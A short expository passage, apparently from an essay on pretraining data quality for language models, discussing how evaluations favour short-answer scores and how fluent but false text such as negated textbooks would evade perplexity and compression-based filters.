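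These experiments measure how useful text is to one kind of neural network, which starts with no knowledge and reads far more than any person could. A human student would get almost nothing from a shuffled page or a million nested brackets, and would probably choose a well-written chapter over thousands of mediocre web pages on the same subject. Most of the experiments also grade the network on short questions with known answers, so a text that improved its judgement or its ability to carry out a long project might not raise its score.

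Mohri and colleagues mention one kind of text that could harm even a large model, which is false text that looks just like good text. They found little of it in Common Crawl. A library of negated textbooks would be close to this kind of text, and it would get about the same perplexity, compression ratio and epiplexity scores as the originals. A physics benchmark would probably reveal the damage after training, but only because someone who knew physics wrote the correct answers.
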